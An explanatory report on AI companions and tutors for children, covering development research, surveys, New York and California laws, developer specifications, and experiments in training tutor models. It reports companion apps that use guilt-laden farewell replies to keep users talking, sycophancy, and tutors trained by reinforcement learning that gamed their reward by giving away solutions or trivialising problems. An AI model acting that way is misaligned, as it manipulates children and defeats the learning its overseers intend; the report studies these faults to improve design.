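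Hirsh-Pasek separates three dangers. A device can disrupt a conversation or displace one by taking up the time. An AI companion might also derail development if a child's brain treats it as a person. She considers disruption and displacement well studied, but said in April 2026 that the effect of derailment was unknown. She and her colleagues were running a study at the time to see whether children are fooled.

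Most figures on AI companions and relationships come from teenagers. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media described to Children and Screens a spring 2025 survey that asked just over 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 17 about AI used as a digital friend or character.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Had used an AI companion at least once | 72% |
| Used one at least a few times a month | about half |
| Found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with people | about a third |
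| Spent about as much time with AI as with friends | 13% |
| Spent more time with AI than with friends | 6% |

About a third of users had also taken a serious problem to an AI companion instead of a person. This could mean that they no longer bothered to tell a parent, or that they had nobody to tell. The survey covered only a single point in time, so its results can't show which. Some users also said they had applied skills they practised with the AI, such as apologising, to real relationships. Maheux suspects the danger is greatest for anxious teenagers, who may turn to a chatbot to avoid people and so become more afraid of them. She says research on this is scarce and much of what she describes is a possible risk.

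Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that only 5.26% of published research had explored relationships and attachment. The figure comes from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, which reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports from 2020 to 2025. If the percentage counts documents, it probably means 2 out of 38. It shows how little attention organisations that write about children and AI have paid to relationships, but it isn't a count of scientific studies.

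### Agreement, love and long goodbyes

An AI companion's constant agreement, declarations of love and tactics for delaying goodbye work in different ways, and a company could remove one and keep the others. Critics often group them together when they describe AI companions as manipulative in general.

An AI companion that always agrees with a child may lead the child to expect classmates to give in too, as Hirsh-Pasek warned in Temple Now, a Temple University publication. Even a homework helper that never mentions affection could have this effect if it praises every answer. But children may not form this expectation, because they learn early that grandparents are softer than parents and might learn that toys are softer still. To find out, researchers would have to watch children with and without such toys negotiate with a classmate.

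Declarations of love give the child a false belief about the toy. A four-year-old who hears "I love you, I missed you" may conclude that the toy suffers when left in a drawer, and may feel guilty about going out to play. The belief can also hurt the child later because, as Brookings notes, the "friend" could vanish overnight if the company shuts down or the Wi-Fi fails. An argumentative toy that professed love would cause this problem as easily as an agreeable one. Hirsh-Pasek has said that a toy says "I love you" 14 times more than a parent does, and on another occasion that AI praises children 14 times more. She gave no source for either claim, so the number is best ignored.

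**Delaying goodbye** takes up a child's time directly, whether or not the child enjoys it. Hirsh-Pasek mentions AI that says a child shouldn't turn it off. The best evidence comes from adults. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps and found that the apps answered roughly four in ten with a manipulative reply, such as a guilty appeal or a hint about something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies kept adults chatting well after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance. The tactics might work better on young children, who have less practice at leaving a conversation politely, but the study didn't include any children.

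Claiming to love a child, prolonging goodbyes and agreeing with the child can all serve a company that earns more when children play for longer. A toy can stop claiming to love a child without harming the game, and it can say goodbye when the child does. Agreement is harder to remove, because a toy that follows a child's lead in pretend play has to agree when the child says the sofa is a submarine.

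### Should children have companions at all?

The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, which represents over 11,000 psychiatrists, advises parents to strongly consider restricting or removing access to AI companions. *AI Chatbots*, its two-page fact sheet from July 2026, calls companions "not safe for children" and argues that they agree too readily, can introduce sexual topics and may keep children from learning social skills at the right age. This reasoning mostly concerns teenagers using apps made for adults, so it applies imperfectly to a plush toy for preschoolers. But even without proof of harm, a doctor can reasonably recommend against a product if its benefits are unproven and it could seriously harm a few children.

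Campaigners reach the same conclusion by looking at the products. Common Sense Media found that AI toys use deliberate bonding techniques to create "emotional attachment by design", and that 27% of the outputs it tested were inappropriate. Better filters could reduce the inappropriate outputs, but the emotional attachment comes from what the companies are selling.

Other researchers want standards. Grindal wants companions for young children to make clear that they aren't human, drop persuasive features and collect less data, which would weaken the incentive to keep children talking. Brookings doesn't want to ban innovation, but asks regulators to consider whether a toy adds to a child's human connections. Roche and colleagues welcome AI that helps adults diagnose a developmental delay early, but regard an AI friend for a baby as fundamentally different. Even AACAP advises parents to use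 AI tools together with their children, so the two camps overlap more than their headlines suggest.

In a January 2026 poll by Common Sense Media, many parents said they hoped AI toys would help their children learn or encourage good behaviour. Children who want to practise talking could gain, and CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) says the Cambridge researchers saw a possible benefit for language. Hirsh-Pasek sees real potential in educational AI for neurodiverse children, and Suskind, who fits cochlear implants, wants technology that helps with developmental differences. A child who rarely has a patient listener may gain more from a companion, which would also have less human company to displace. Isabelle Hau of Stanford told the webinar that families are getting smaller and living further from relatives. That could be a reason to buy such a child a companion,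 or to spend the money on visiting relatives instead.

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and studies could narrow them.

| Factual question | A study that would help |
|---|---|
| Do children with a companion talk less with their families? | Give the toy to some families at random and record talk at home for several months |
| Do they confide less in adults? | Ask the same children, before and after, whom they would tell about a problem |
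| Do children with a disability gain from it? | Compare it with the same hours of help from a person, or from a simpler device |

Research can't settle the remaining disagreements. People can agree that the evidence is thin and still disagree about who should bear the risk while researchers collect more. They also disagree about whether a parent or a legislature should decide, and about whether it is wrong for a machine that may feel nothing to tell a child "I love you." A parent who thinks it is wrong has a reason to refuse the toy even if it does the child no harm.

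### Designs that bring people in

Shah and Murphy-Reuter saw a small example of the wrong design when the children's toy ran low on battery and told the five-year-old to find a charger. He began searching the house alone. They suggest that a toy should send the child to a trusted adult instead. It could say, "I'm nearly out of power. Can you ask a grown-up to help?" without needing more advanced technology. After the submarine game, a toy could also suggest telling Grandad where his hat turned up. Shah and Murphy-Reuter list which features strengthen human relationships as one of the questions research still has to answer.

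In 2018, Brian Scassellati and colleagues tested a related design. They put a robot in the homes of 12 autistic children aged 6 to 12 for a month, and it played social games with the child and a caregiver together for half an hour a day. The children became better at sharing attention with an adult, even when the robot was absent. This is the right kind of test because it measured what the children did with people afterwards. But the study was tiny and had no comparison group, and the robot ran structured games, so the results are weak evidence about open-ended chat.

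In a larger trial, published in 2015, Talia Berkowitz and colleagues gave the families of 587 first-graders either an app with short maths stories for parents and children to discuss or a similar app about reading. They reported gains in maths for children whose families used the maths app regularly, especially where parents were anxious about maths. Michael Frank reanalysed the data and found no significant overall effect, so shared use is promising but not guaranteed to help.

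Designs like these also remove a main reason for buying a companion. Parents often want a toy that occupies a child while they cook, and Suskind doesn't blame them for needing a 20-minute break. Families will probably stop using a toy that keeps calling for a parent. It might work better for the toy to save one thing for later, such as a drawing the child can show at dinner.

Natural endings fit more easily into a busy evening. Alexis Hiniker and colleagues asked families with children aged one to five to record how screen time ended, and reported in 2016 that children accepted the end more easily when it came at a natural stopping point, such as the end of an episode. Two-minute warnings tended to make stopping harder. The study was observational and covered ordinary screens, not AI companions. Still, a companion could reasonably finish the story, say goodnight and stop, without promising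 a surprise tomorrow.

The simplest change is for the toy to stop claiming to be the child's friend. It could say, "I'm a toy that plays stories with you." The child may still call it a friend, as children have always done with their teddy bears without being prompted.

### What the law says in December 2026

Legislators in New York and California have imposed multi-year bans on the sale of toys with built-in AI companions without waiting for better evidence. Both states also regulate chatbots that children use on other devices.

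| Law | Main rule | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| New York, AI companions | Reminders every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human; a plan for users who mention suicide or self-harm | In force since November 2025 |
| New York, S. 9051-B | No "unsafe" companion features for under-18s | 1 January 2027 |
| New York, S. 9408-A | No making or selling of chatbot toys for five years | About 22 February 2027 |
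| California, SB 867 | No making or selling of toys with companion chatbots until 2031 | 1 January 2027, if it follows the usual timetable |

The New York law already in force covers adults as well as children (WSHU, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a newer ban, on AI chatbot toys, on 24 November (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). It takes effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, so it won't affect sales this Christmas. Sellers then risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, but families can still use toys they already own (New York State Senate, *S. 9408--A*, 2026).

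On 10 September, California's governor approved a ban on toys that include companion chatbots (GovBuddy, *Senate Bill No. 867*, 2026). The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, describes a four-year pause on such toys for children under 16, to give lawmakers time to set safety rules. Kantra (2026), in *California moves to ban AI chatbot toys for kids under 16*, gives the end date as 1 January 2031. Opponents included the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, which argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the ban denies children potentially beneficial technology. A ban also makes it harder to learn whether a better toy would help, although the New York text prohibits making and selling toys and doesn't mention research.

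California also passed laws on chatbots in general. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that developers in California must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) adds that the September laws limit chatbot sessions.

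The United States has no comparable national ban. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill described by Brookings, would ban AI companions for minors, and Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* mentions a separate federal bill on AI toys. The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. That would cover a toy that encourages a child to do something dangerous, but probably not one that is merely too agreeable.

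New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a law on companion features, goes furthest in regulating how a companion may talk. It lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature, including flattery, emotional appeals, claims to a personal relationship with the user, and encouragement to keep conversations secret or avoid seeking help from adults. Several of these rules address psychologists' worries that companions agree with children, declare love for them and replace the people they would confide in. A toy that begged a child not to leave would probably break the rule on emotional appeals, although the law doesn't mention goodbyes. Operators must check users' ages and face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

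The law's wording could also restrict good companions. It forbids output suggesting that the companion is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. Read literally, that prohibits a dragon who wants the treasure, even one the child invented. The law also forbids using "matters personal to the user" from an earlier session, which might stop a tutor from remembering that a child struggled with 8 + 5 last week and now needs less help. The ban on claiming a professional or authority role could apply to a chatbot that plays teacher.

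In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council objected that the bill would cover educational tools that benefit children. The law exempts some tools for research or technical assistance, but only if they can't talk about anything else. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." The attorney general can issue regulations that might clarify this. Until then, a cautious company may find it safer to remove the dragon character than to determine whether the child was leading the game.

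## How could the aim be written down for a model to follow?

Developers write much of the guidance for an AI companion's language model in ordinary prose. A company that builds a toy on another firm's model writes instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The firm that made the model has usually also trained it on a longer document about its general behavior. Either text could include the aim that the child should end up more able without the companion. The difficulty is wording that aim so that the model responds sensibly to both a five-year-old who asks about the moon and a nine-year-old who wants to go to bed.

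### Why "be helpful" isn't enough

Suppose a tired nine-year-old boy has finished eight of his ten fraction problems one evening. He has just written that 3/4 + 1/8 = 4/12, and he asks his AI companion for the right answer. An assistant designed to be helpful says 7/8, and the boy is pleased.

A nine-year-old who is given the answer 7/8 can tell that it came quickly, but not whether he will be able to add fractions on Friday, when any benefit of working it out would appear. The teenagers in the Turkish trial didn't notice that plain GPT-4 had set them back, and a nine-year-old is unlikely to judge better. A company that improves its model by asking users which replies they like will therefore tend to favour the quick 7/8. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a related fault called sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear instead of what is true and helpful.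 A check for flattery or falsehood wouldn't catch the problem here, because 7/8 is correct.

Developers have a richer idea of helpfulness than this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, asks the model to consider what a person wants right now, the deeper goal behind the request, and the person's long-term wellbeing. For an adult, the first two usually agree. A programmer who wants one bug fixed also wants the whole program to work. But the boy's deeper goal is to be finished. His teacher, who isn't in the conversation, is the one who wants him to learn to add fractions.

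### A rule, a reason or a result

A company could write a fixed rule, such as "never give the answer". Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are predictable, make violations easy to see, and make a model harder to manipulate. A parent reading a transcript could check this rule in a minute. But the five-year-old in the car may look at the fence and the hill, decide that the moon likes her, and ask again. She doesn't know that distance matters, and under the rule the companion can't tell her. The boy gets one hint after another until he cries or asks his sister. The company could add exceptions for poisonous berries, dinosaur names and everything else a child can't or shouldn't work out, but each exception would make the rule harder to check.

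Training a model on a narrow rule may also change more than the company intended. Askell and colleagues give the example of a model trained to always recommend professional help when someone is upset, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs. A model trained to refuse a crying child might generalize just as badly, although nobody seems to have tested this in a children's companion.

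The alternative, which Anthropic generally prefers, is to state a principle and the reason for it. An example is "Help children in ways that leave them more able to manage without you, because an ability grows when a child uses it." Anthropic thinks explaining its reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. A model that had learned the reason could infer that telling a child a dinosaur's name does no harm.

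In the moon example, though, this principle could support either the full explanation or the question about the fence. The better choice depends on what the girl will understand next month, which the companion doesn't know, and if it chose badly, nobody could say which words it had disobeyed. The principle is also easy to argue with. The boy can say that he does understand fractions, only wants to check, and will do two extra problems tomorrow. All of this may be true, and a model that tends to please people will probably accept it.

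The company could instead state the result it wants, such as "maximize what the child can do alone a month from now", and leave the method to the model. This is closest to the test of unaided performance. But the companion can't observe that result during the conversation, so it would have to aim at something it could measure. Nobody is going to test the girl about the moon, so a companion that aimed at test scores might turn the drive into counting practice. The boy does have a test on Friday, and the companion could perhaps raise his mark by keeping him at the table until ten, but the mark wouldn't measure the sleep he lost.

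A mixture of firm rules and explained principles seems best. Askell and colleagues think firm rules make most sense where mistakes are severe, where a model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Danger clearly calls for a firm rule. Saying goodbye arguably does too, because a company that earns more from longer play has a reason to bend that rule. Explained principles can cover most of the rest. The resulting text is better used by researchers outside the conversation who want to know whether the wording works.

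### What the developers have published

Anthropic's document says Claude shouldn't encourage people to rely on it when this isn't in their genuine interest, and that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. For children, this inference would matter most, since few nine-year-olds say they want to get better at fractions.

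But the test suits adults. Askell and colleagues repeatedly ask Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. A five-year-old can't reflect on whether to depend on a talking bear, so someone else would have to do it for her.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganized it around five values. One is human agency, and the others are care, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and being faithful to what people intend. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A child's AI companion ought to do something close to this.

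The same Spec limits how far a model may go in deciding what is good for someone. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns that a model fails people when they most need it if it only follows instructions literally or seeks immediate approval, but risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. Under the Spec, the model may raise things the person has overlooked and help them reflect, but must not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. So it could remind the boy of Friday's test, but couldn't conclude that he would rather learn than finish. That seems right for an adult, but a parent would often make exactly that decision for a nine-year-old.

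The Spec also ranks instructions. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override some of its principles, and that hints in the context are enough to override weaker defaults. If "let the child do the thinking" were one of these defaults, a child could switch it off by saying "just tell me." A toy company that wanted the principle to hold would have to put it in its own instructions, which outrank the child's. Even then, the model might not follow it reliably. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

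OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announces separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. The four commitments are to put safety first, to encourage support from real people, to treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and to be clear about what to expect. None of them is about learning or practice. A comment from the American Psychological Association in the announcement comes closest, since it wants adults to encourage independent thinking by supervising young people's use of AI. The association also asks for more protection at younger ages, but eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* gives 13 as ChatGPT's minimum age, which excludes nearly all the children who play with talking toys. OpenAI has also released teen safety policies for outside developers to use in their own products.

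Study modes are the closest existing example of instructions for holding back answers. OpenAI launched one for ChatGPT in July 2025. It said the mode worked through instructions it had written with teachers and researchers, and that it hoped to train the behaviour into its models later. The programmer Simon Willison soon published what appeared to be the text. The instructions told the model not to do the user's homework, not to solve a maths problem in its first reply, and to ask one question at a time. If users didn't give their level, the model was to explain things as it would to a tenth-grader (age 15 or 16).

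Google's Guided Learning, which teachers used in the Sierra Leone trial, and Anthropic's learning mode also appeared in 2025 as options that a user selects. It is reasonable to let an adult leave such a mode at will, but a child can also leave it at half past eight in the evening, when he is least likely to use that freedom well.

| Text | Age of users | On doing one's own thinking | Can a young user set it aside? |
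|---|---|---|---|
| *Claude's Constitution*, January 2026 | Anthropic's own app is for adults; other companies can build products for minors | Reliance should be the kind a person would endorse on reflection | The user's wishes count, along with long-term wellbeing |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2026 | ChatGPT is open from 13 | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act | Depends on how the Spec ranks the principle |
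| OpenAI's under-18 principles, December 2025 | 13 to 17 | No specific commitment | Not by choice; an adult placed there by mistake can prove their age |
| ChatGPT's study mode, as launched in July 2025 | ChatGPT users | Questions and hints before solutions | Yes, at any time; parents and schools couldn't lock it on |

### What researchers have proposed

Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of AI and people under 18, published between 2019 and 2026. None of the protective measures in those studies involved shaping the model's own aims. The developers' documents may have so little for young children because researchers who study children take the model as given and the people who shape models don't study children.

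For learning, the studies in the review propose hints before full solutions, unfinished pieces of code for children to complete, and help that stops once the learner shows understanding. But Saha and colleagues found that withholding answers didn't solve the problem by itself. In one study, step-by-step help with writing made weaker students more reliant on the AI, because they had to work through long feedback in limited lesson time. The tired boy is in a similar position, since each hint gives him more to think about. The study recommended adjusting help to the student's ability, motivation and available time.

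One proposal for companions is a bounded backstory, which limits what a character says about its own life. A toy bear could be called Barnaby and like honey, but it shouldn't have a lonely childhood that a four-year-old might feel responsible for. Other proposals are natural stopping points in conversations and encouragement to spend time with people. These mostly respond to problems among teenagers who use companion apps. Abrupt limits can backfire because young people may move to another app. Saha and colleagues add that it is hard to tell imaginative play from unhealthy dependence.

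The review counted 52 protective measures of all kinds, and researchers had evaluated only 13 of them. No study tested whether graduated help made students less reliant on AI over time, and none followed a companion's users for long enough to see whether stopping points or bounded backstories reduced their attachment, so all three are sensible guesses for now.

### A sample specification

The text below illustrates how a toy company might combine rules and reasons. No company uses it, and nobody has tested it. It addresses the model directly.

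> Your aim is to leave the child able to do more without you. Children get better at what they do themselves, so leave them the work they are ready for, and don't make them do the rest. If the child may be in danger, hurt or badly upset, ignore the other rules, say what to do in a few plain words and send the child to a grown-up. If you can't tell whether the child is talking to you, stay quiet. Work out whether the child is playing, wants to know something or is practising a skill, and ask one short question if you can't tell. When the child is playing, follow their story, add one thing at most, then leave room. When the child wants to know something, tell them, but if they could see or try part of it themselves, suggest that once first. When the child is practising, find out what they have tried and give the least help that makes the next step possible. After two more failed tries, show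 how it's done. If you are holding something back, say so. Don't pretend outside a game, and don't claim to have feelings. Stop when the child wants to, seems tired or has finished, and don't suggest anything new. If there is something worth telling a person, mention it as you say goodbye. Parents can change the rules on when to stay quiet, how to work out what the child is doing, and how to help with play, questions and practice, but nobody can switch off the rules on danger, honesty and stopping.

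When the girl in the car asks Barnaby why the moon is following them, she isn't in danger, she has used the toy's name, and she wants to know something, so line 5 applies. She can see part of the answer through the window, and the companion suggests comparing the fence with the hill. If she says the fence goes past faster, it can tell her that the hill is further away than the fence, and the moon much further still. If she just repeats her question, the companion explains, because it has already made its one suggestion.

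The boy is practising, so the companion looks at what he has tried. He has added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, which gives 4/12, or one third. The least help might be to ask whether a third is more or less than the three quarters he started with. If he sees that his answer can't be right but doesn't know what to do next, the companion can ask how many eighths make a quarter.

Suppose he answers, "I don't care, just tell me." Under line 6, the companion should have him try again, but under line 8, it should stop when a child seems tired. The companion has to use the aim to choose between them, and a tired child will learn little from a third hint. It could say, "I can show you this one, or you can leave it and tell your teacher where you got stuck." If he chooses to see it, the companion shows that 3/4 is 6/8, adds the 1/8 and gets 7/8. It doesn't offer a similar problem afterwards,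 as it might have at four in the afternoon. If he leaves it, his teacher will learn more from a note reading "stuck on number 9" than from a copied answer.

Pretend play makes it harder to write a rule for emergencies. A child pretending the sofa is a submarine might shout, "Help, I'm drowning!" A toy with only a microphone can't be sure whether the child is on a sofa or in a bath. Treating every such shout as an emergency would spoil many games, but playing along with a real one could end terribly. The toy could say, "If that's real, shout for a grown-up! If it's the game, grab my rope." This barely interrupts the game, but a child in real trouble may not hear it, and no wording would make it safe to rely on a toy to supervise a child in the bath.

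Examples like this should go into the specification along with the rules. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The example of the berries on the bush would have the same problem, but those of the drowning captain and the tired boy require judgment.

Some lines shouldn't depend on the model alone. Saha and colleagues report that in longer conversations, some systems failed to retain earlier instructions. A toy could use an ordinary timer to prompt the model to finish the story, and then switch itself off. The number of failed tries in line 6 is a guess.

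### Who decides what is good for the child?

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. An adult who asked for the sum of two fractions and got a hint could fairly call that paternalistic. Adults overrule children every day, about bedtimes and brushing teeth, and few people object. Whether a company may do the same is a harder question. A parent knows the child, can change their mind and has to live with the result, whereas the company has never met the child and its instructions to the model apply to every child who owns the toy.

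AI companies' own rankings of whose instructions come first have no obvious place for a parent. In OpenAI's ranking, as Newsroom America describes it, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. In a toy, the child is the user, so the parent has a say only if the toy company provides one, for example through a settings page.

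OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) argues that responsibility for making AI safe for young people shouldn't fall mainly on parents or on young people. That is a good reason for a toy company to set fixed rules on danger, honesty and stopping, but it doesn't give the company authority to decide that a boy should spend his evening on fractions. Parents are better placed to choose which skills to practise and how much help to give. A parent may want the companion to supply the last two answers tonight, as parents have always done themselves. A school that wants hints only can set that rule in the tools it provides for homework.

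The child needs some authority too, including over what to play and when to stop. Saha and colleagues found that children preferred AI that made suggestions but left important choices to them. They also describe a risk from adults, since some parents physically guided their children's selections on a system meant to help minimally verbal autistic children express themselves. If a settings page let parents control everything, the companion could become another way for adults to tell the child what to do.

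Anthropic's test of what a person would endorse on reflection could still help here if the child is asked in a calm moment. On Saturday morning, the boy could choose whether he wants hints or answers when he gets stuck on a school night, and how many hints are enough. He would then be following his own decision, and he could change it the next Saturday. This is more modest than asking what the child will be glad of as an adult, which could justify almost anything, including four hours of piano a day. A five-year-old can't plan ahead like the boy, so her parents would have to choose, and they should hand over the choice as she grows.

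### Saying that the answer exists

A companion can hold back an answer openly or secretly. To do it secretly, it might say "Hmm, I'm not sure" when asked for 3/4 + 1/8, or give a deliberately vague explanation. Askell and colleagues rule this out for Claude, which shouldn't tell even white lies. If Claude helps only in part, it should make that clear and not imply that a weaker answer is its best, but it doesn't have to give its reasons.

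A short explanation is enough for a child, such as "I know this one, but you're close. Do you want a hint?" A child who knows the toy has the answer will probably keep asking for it, but hiding that could damage the child's trust in the toy, which matters more. Longer explanations don't help much because they can overwhelm children, as Saha and colleagues note. The toy helps more by mentioning a concrete limit when it matters, such as "I can't see your page, so read me what you wrote."

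The people who buy a toy usually can't see the instructions behind it. Parents should be able to read them without a programmer's help, and ten lines of instructions would fit on the side of the box.

### Age, disability and how families teach

A child's age is a poor guide to how much help they need. OpenAI's policy of treating a user as under 18 when it can't tell their age is sensible for safety, because a mistake does little harm to an adult. But when a model is giving help, guessing too young or too old does harm. A nine-year-old will feel insulted by hints meant for a five-year-old and be lost with hints meant for a fifteen-year-old. What the child has already tried is better evidence, so line 6 begins with it. Age matters more for the other lines, such as those on how long to wait before speaking and whether a child understands that a character is pretending.

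Line 2 could silence a child whose speech the toy doesn't recognize. Saha and colleagues describe systems that cut children off before they finished or couldn't follow local accents. A child who fails a written problem twice may be unable to read the question, and a dyslexic child who has it read aloud can still do all of the maths. The review also describes educational systems that treated autistic traits as problems to correct. A specification that treated eye contact or quick replies as signs of effort would repeat that mistake. Parents therefore need to be able to change these lines, ideally with advice from someone who knows the child's disability.

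The sample specification also relies on a particular way of teaching, in which an adult asks a child questions the adult can already answer, such as "Which goes past faster, the fence or the hill?" In the 1970s, the anthropologist Shirley Brice Heath studied a Black working-class community in the southeastern United States where adults rarely asked small children such questions. Teachers asked them all the time, and the children often didn't know what kind of reply the teachers wanted. A child from a similar home might take Barnaby's question as a trick.

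In other places, children learn a lot by watching. In a 2009 study by Maricela Correa-Chávez and Barbara Rogoff, children aged about 5 to 11 waited while an adult showed a brother or sister how to make a toy. Guatemalan Mayan children whose mothers had little schooling paid more attention to the lesson than European American children did, and later needed less help to make the toy themselves. For them, "watch this, then you try" may work better than a string of questions. Demonstrations also worked as well as contingent support for three-year-olds building the pyramid, so a company would probably lose little by letting families set a companion to show first and ask later.

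## How could a model be trained to do this, and how would anyone know it worked?

A toy company can give the model its specification before every conversation, or train the model to follow it without a reminder. Nearly all the research on how to do this concerns tutors for school maths, because a computer can easily check whether an answer is right. The main training experiments used other programs in place of pupils, and the developers haven't yet tested the tutors with children.

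### Writing instructions

Written instructions are the easiest method, and they can change a model's behaviour a lot. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) had several models tutor a *simulated student*, a program that plays the learner, in 100 maths conversations. With only a plain request to tutor, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.67 out of 1 for not helping too much. It scored 0.97 when the instructions also listed the scoring program's criteria. Because the tutors were given these criteria, the higher score is evidence that models can follow such instructions, but not that students would learn more.

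Models don't always follow instructions to act as a tutor. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, gave GPT-4o this instruction, and it still gave away the solution in 35% of conversations. In Macina and colleagues' newer test, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 5%, although the two tests used different judges.

In *LearnLM* (2024), Google trained models to follow teaching instructions. This approach would suit a toy that lets parents choose between hints and demonstrations, because the company could change the instructions without retraining the model.

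### Copying good tutors

*Fine-tuning* gives a trained model further training on a smaller set of examples. When the examples are tutoring conversations, the model becomes more likely to reply as the tutor did, so this helps only if the tutors were good. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the replies of human tutors. GPT-4o then marked the replies from 1 to 10 for accuracy and guidance. The human tutors averaged 7.0. The small model's score fell from 7.2 to 4.7 after fine-tuning, probably because many of the human tutors had just told the student to try again.

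The same small model scored 8.9 after copying GPT-4o's replies instead. That score may be too high, since GPT-4o was also the judge and may prefer replies like its own.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at the subject it teaches. When Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations their judges had approved, its score on a set of hard maths problems fell from 75% to 66%.

Good tutoring conversations are scarce, so developers often generate them. *How Real Is AI Tutoring?* (2025) describes a method with three AI agents. A teacher asks guiding questions, a student with gaps in its knowledge replies, and a "dean" checks the quality and decides whose turn it is. A company could generate pretend play in the same way, but its toy would then learn from an AI's imitation of a four-year-old.

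### Ranking replies

A model can also learn from comparisons between better and worse replies. Scarlatos and colleagues collected four possible replies at each point in a conversation, one from a human tutor and three from language models, and scored each one:

score = λ × chance that the student's next answer is correct + (1 − λ) × teaching mark

A second program predicted the chance of a correct answer, and GPT-4o gave the teaching mark, rescaled from 0 to 1. The researchers set λ, the weight on correct answers, to 0.5. Whenever two replies' scores differed by more than 0.1, training made the higher-scoring reply more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely, while limiting how far the model could change from its original version.

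In one conversation, a student is working out the profit on strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sell for $30 a half dozen, but has forgotten to subtract the cost. The human tutor's reply, which points out that the strawberries cost money and tells the student to try again, scores roughly 0.35. The trained model's reply, "If $50 is for 12, how much is $50 divided by 2?", scores 0.92.

Overall, the predicted chance of a correct next answer was 0.65 with the trained model, 0.49 with GPT-4o and 0.45 with the human tutors. Because the score depends on the next answer, a tutor can raise it by asking easier questions. For example, a student asked to halve 50 can answer correctly without understanding profit. Two university students who compared the replies preferred the trained model's, but they hardly agreed about which replies would lead to a correct answer.

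### Rewarding whole conversations

In *reinforcement learning*, the tutor holds many complete conversations and receives a score, the *reward*, at the end of each. Training then makes the tutor more likely to give the kinds of reply that led to high scores. Scoring whole conversations suits tutoring because a question may not help the student until several turns later. Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than researchers could hold with real children, so they use simulated students.

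Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a small model on 10,000 maths problems with this reward:

reward = share of the student's later attempts that are correct − λ × penalty

The penalty is 1 if an automated judge finds that the tutor gave away the solution or taught badly, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate, in percentage points | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
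|---|---|---|
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash, for comparison | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without the penalty, the tutor learned to give the solution nearly every time. Tutors with a low penalty also found shortcuts, such as reducing a problem to "2+3=?"

The student in this experiment retried the same problem with the whole conversation still in view, so it could copy the answer. It was like letting the nine-year-old take Friday's fractions test with the companion's solution on his desk. Macina and colleagues therefore gave their simulated student a new problem with different numbers or a different story, and hid everything the tutor had said. The student could see only what it had written itself. They measured the gain as a share of the possible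 improvement:

gain = (success rate after − success rate before) ÷ (1 − success rate before)

A student who goes from 40% to 55% has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25. If the tutor said anything false or handed over the solution, it received a fixed penalty instead.

The largest model trained this way, EDUARDO-27B, raised the student's gain from 0.22 to 0.29. It gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, the same as before training. An automated scorer rated its replies above those of human teachers 89% of the time in one set of conversations, up from 82%, but in another set the figure fell from 84% to 82%.

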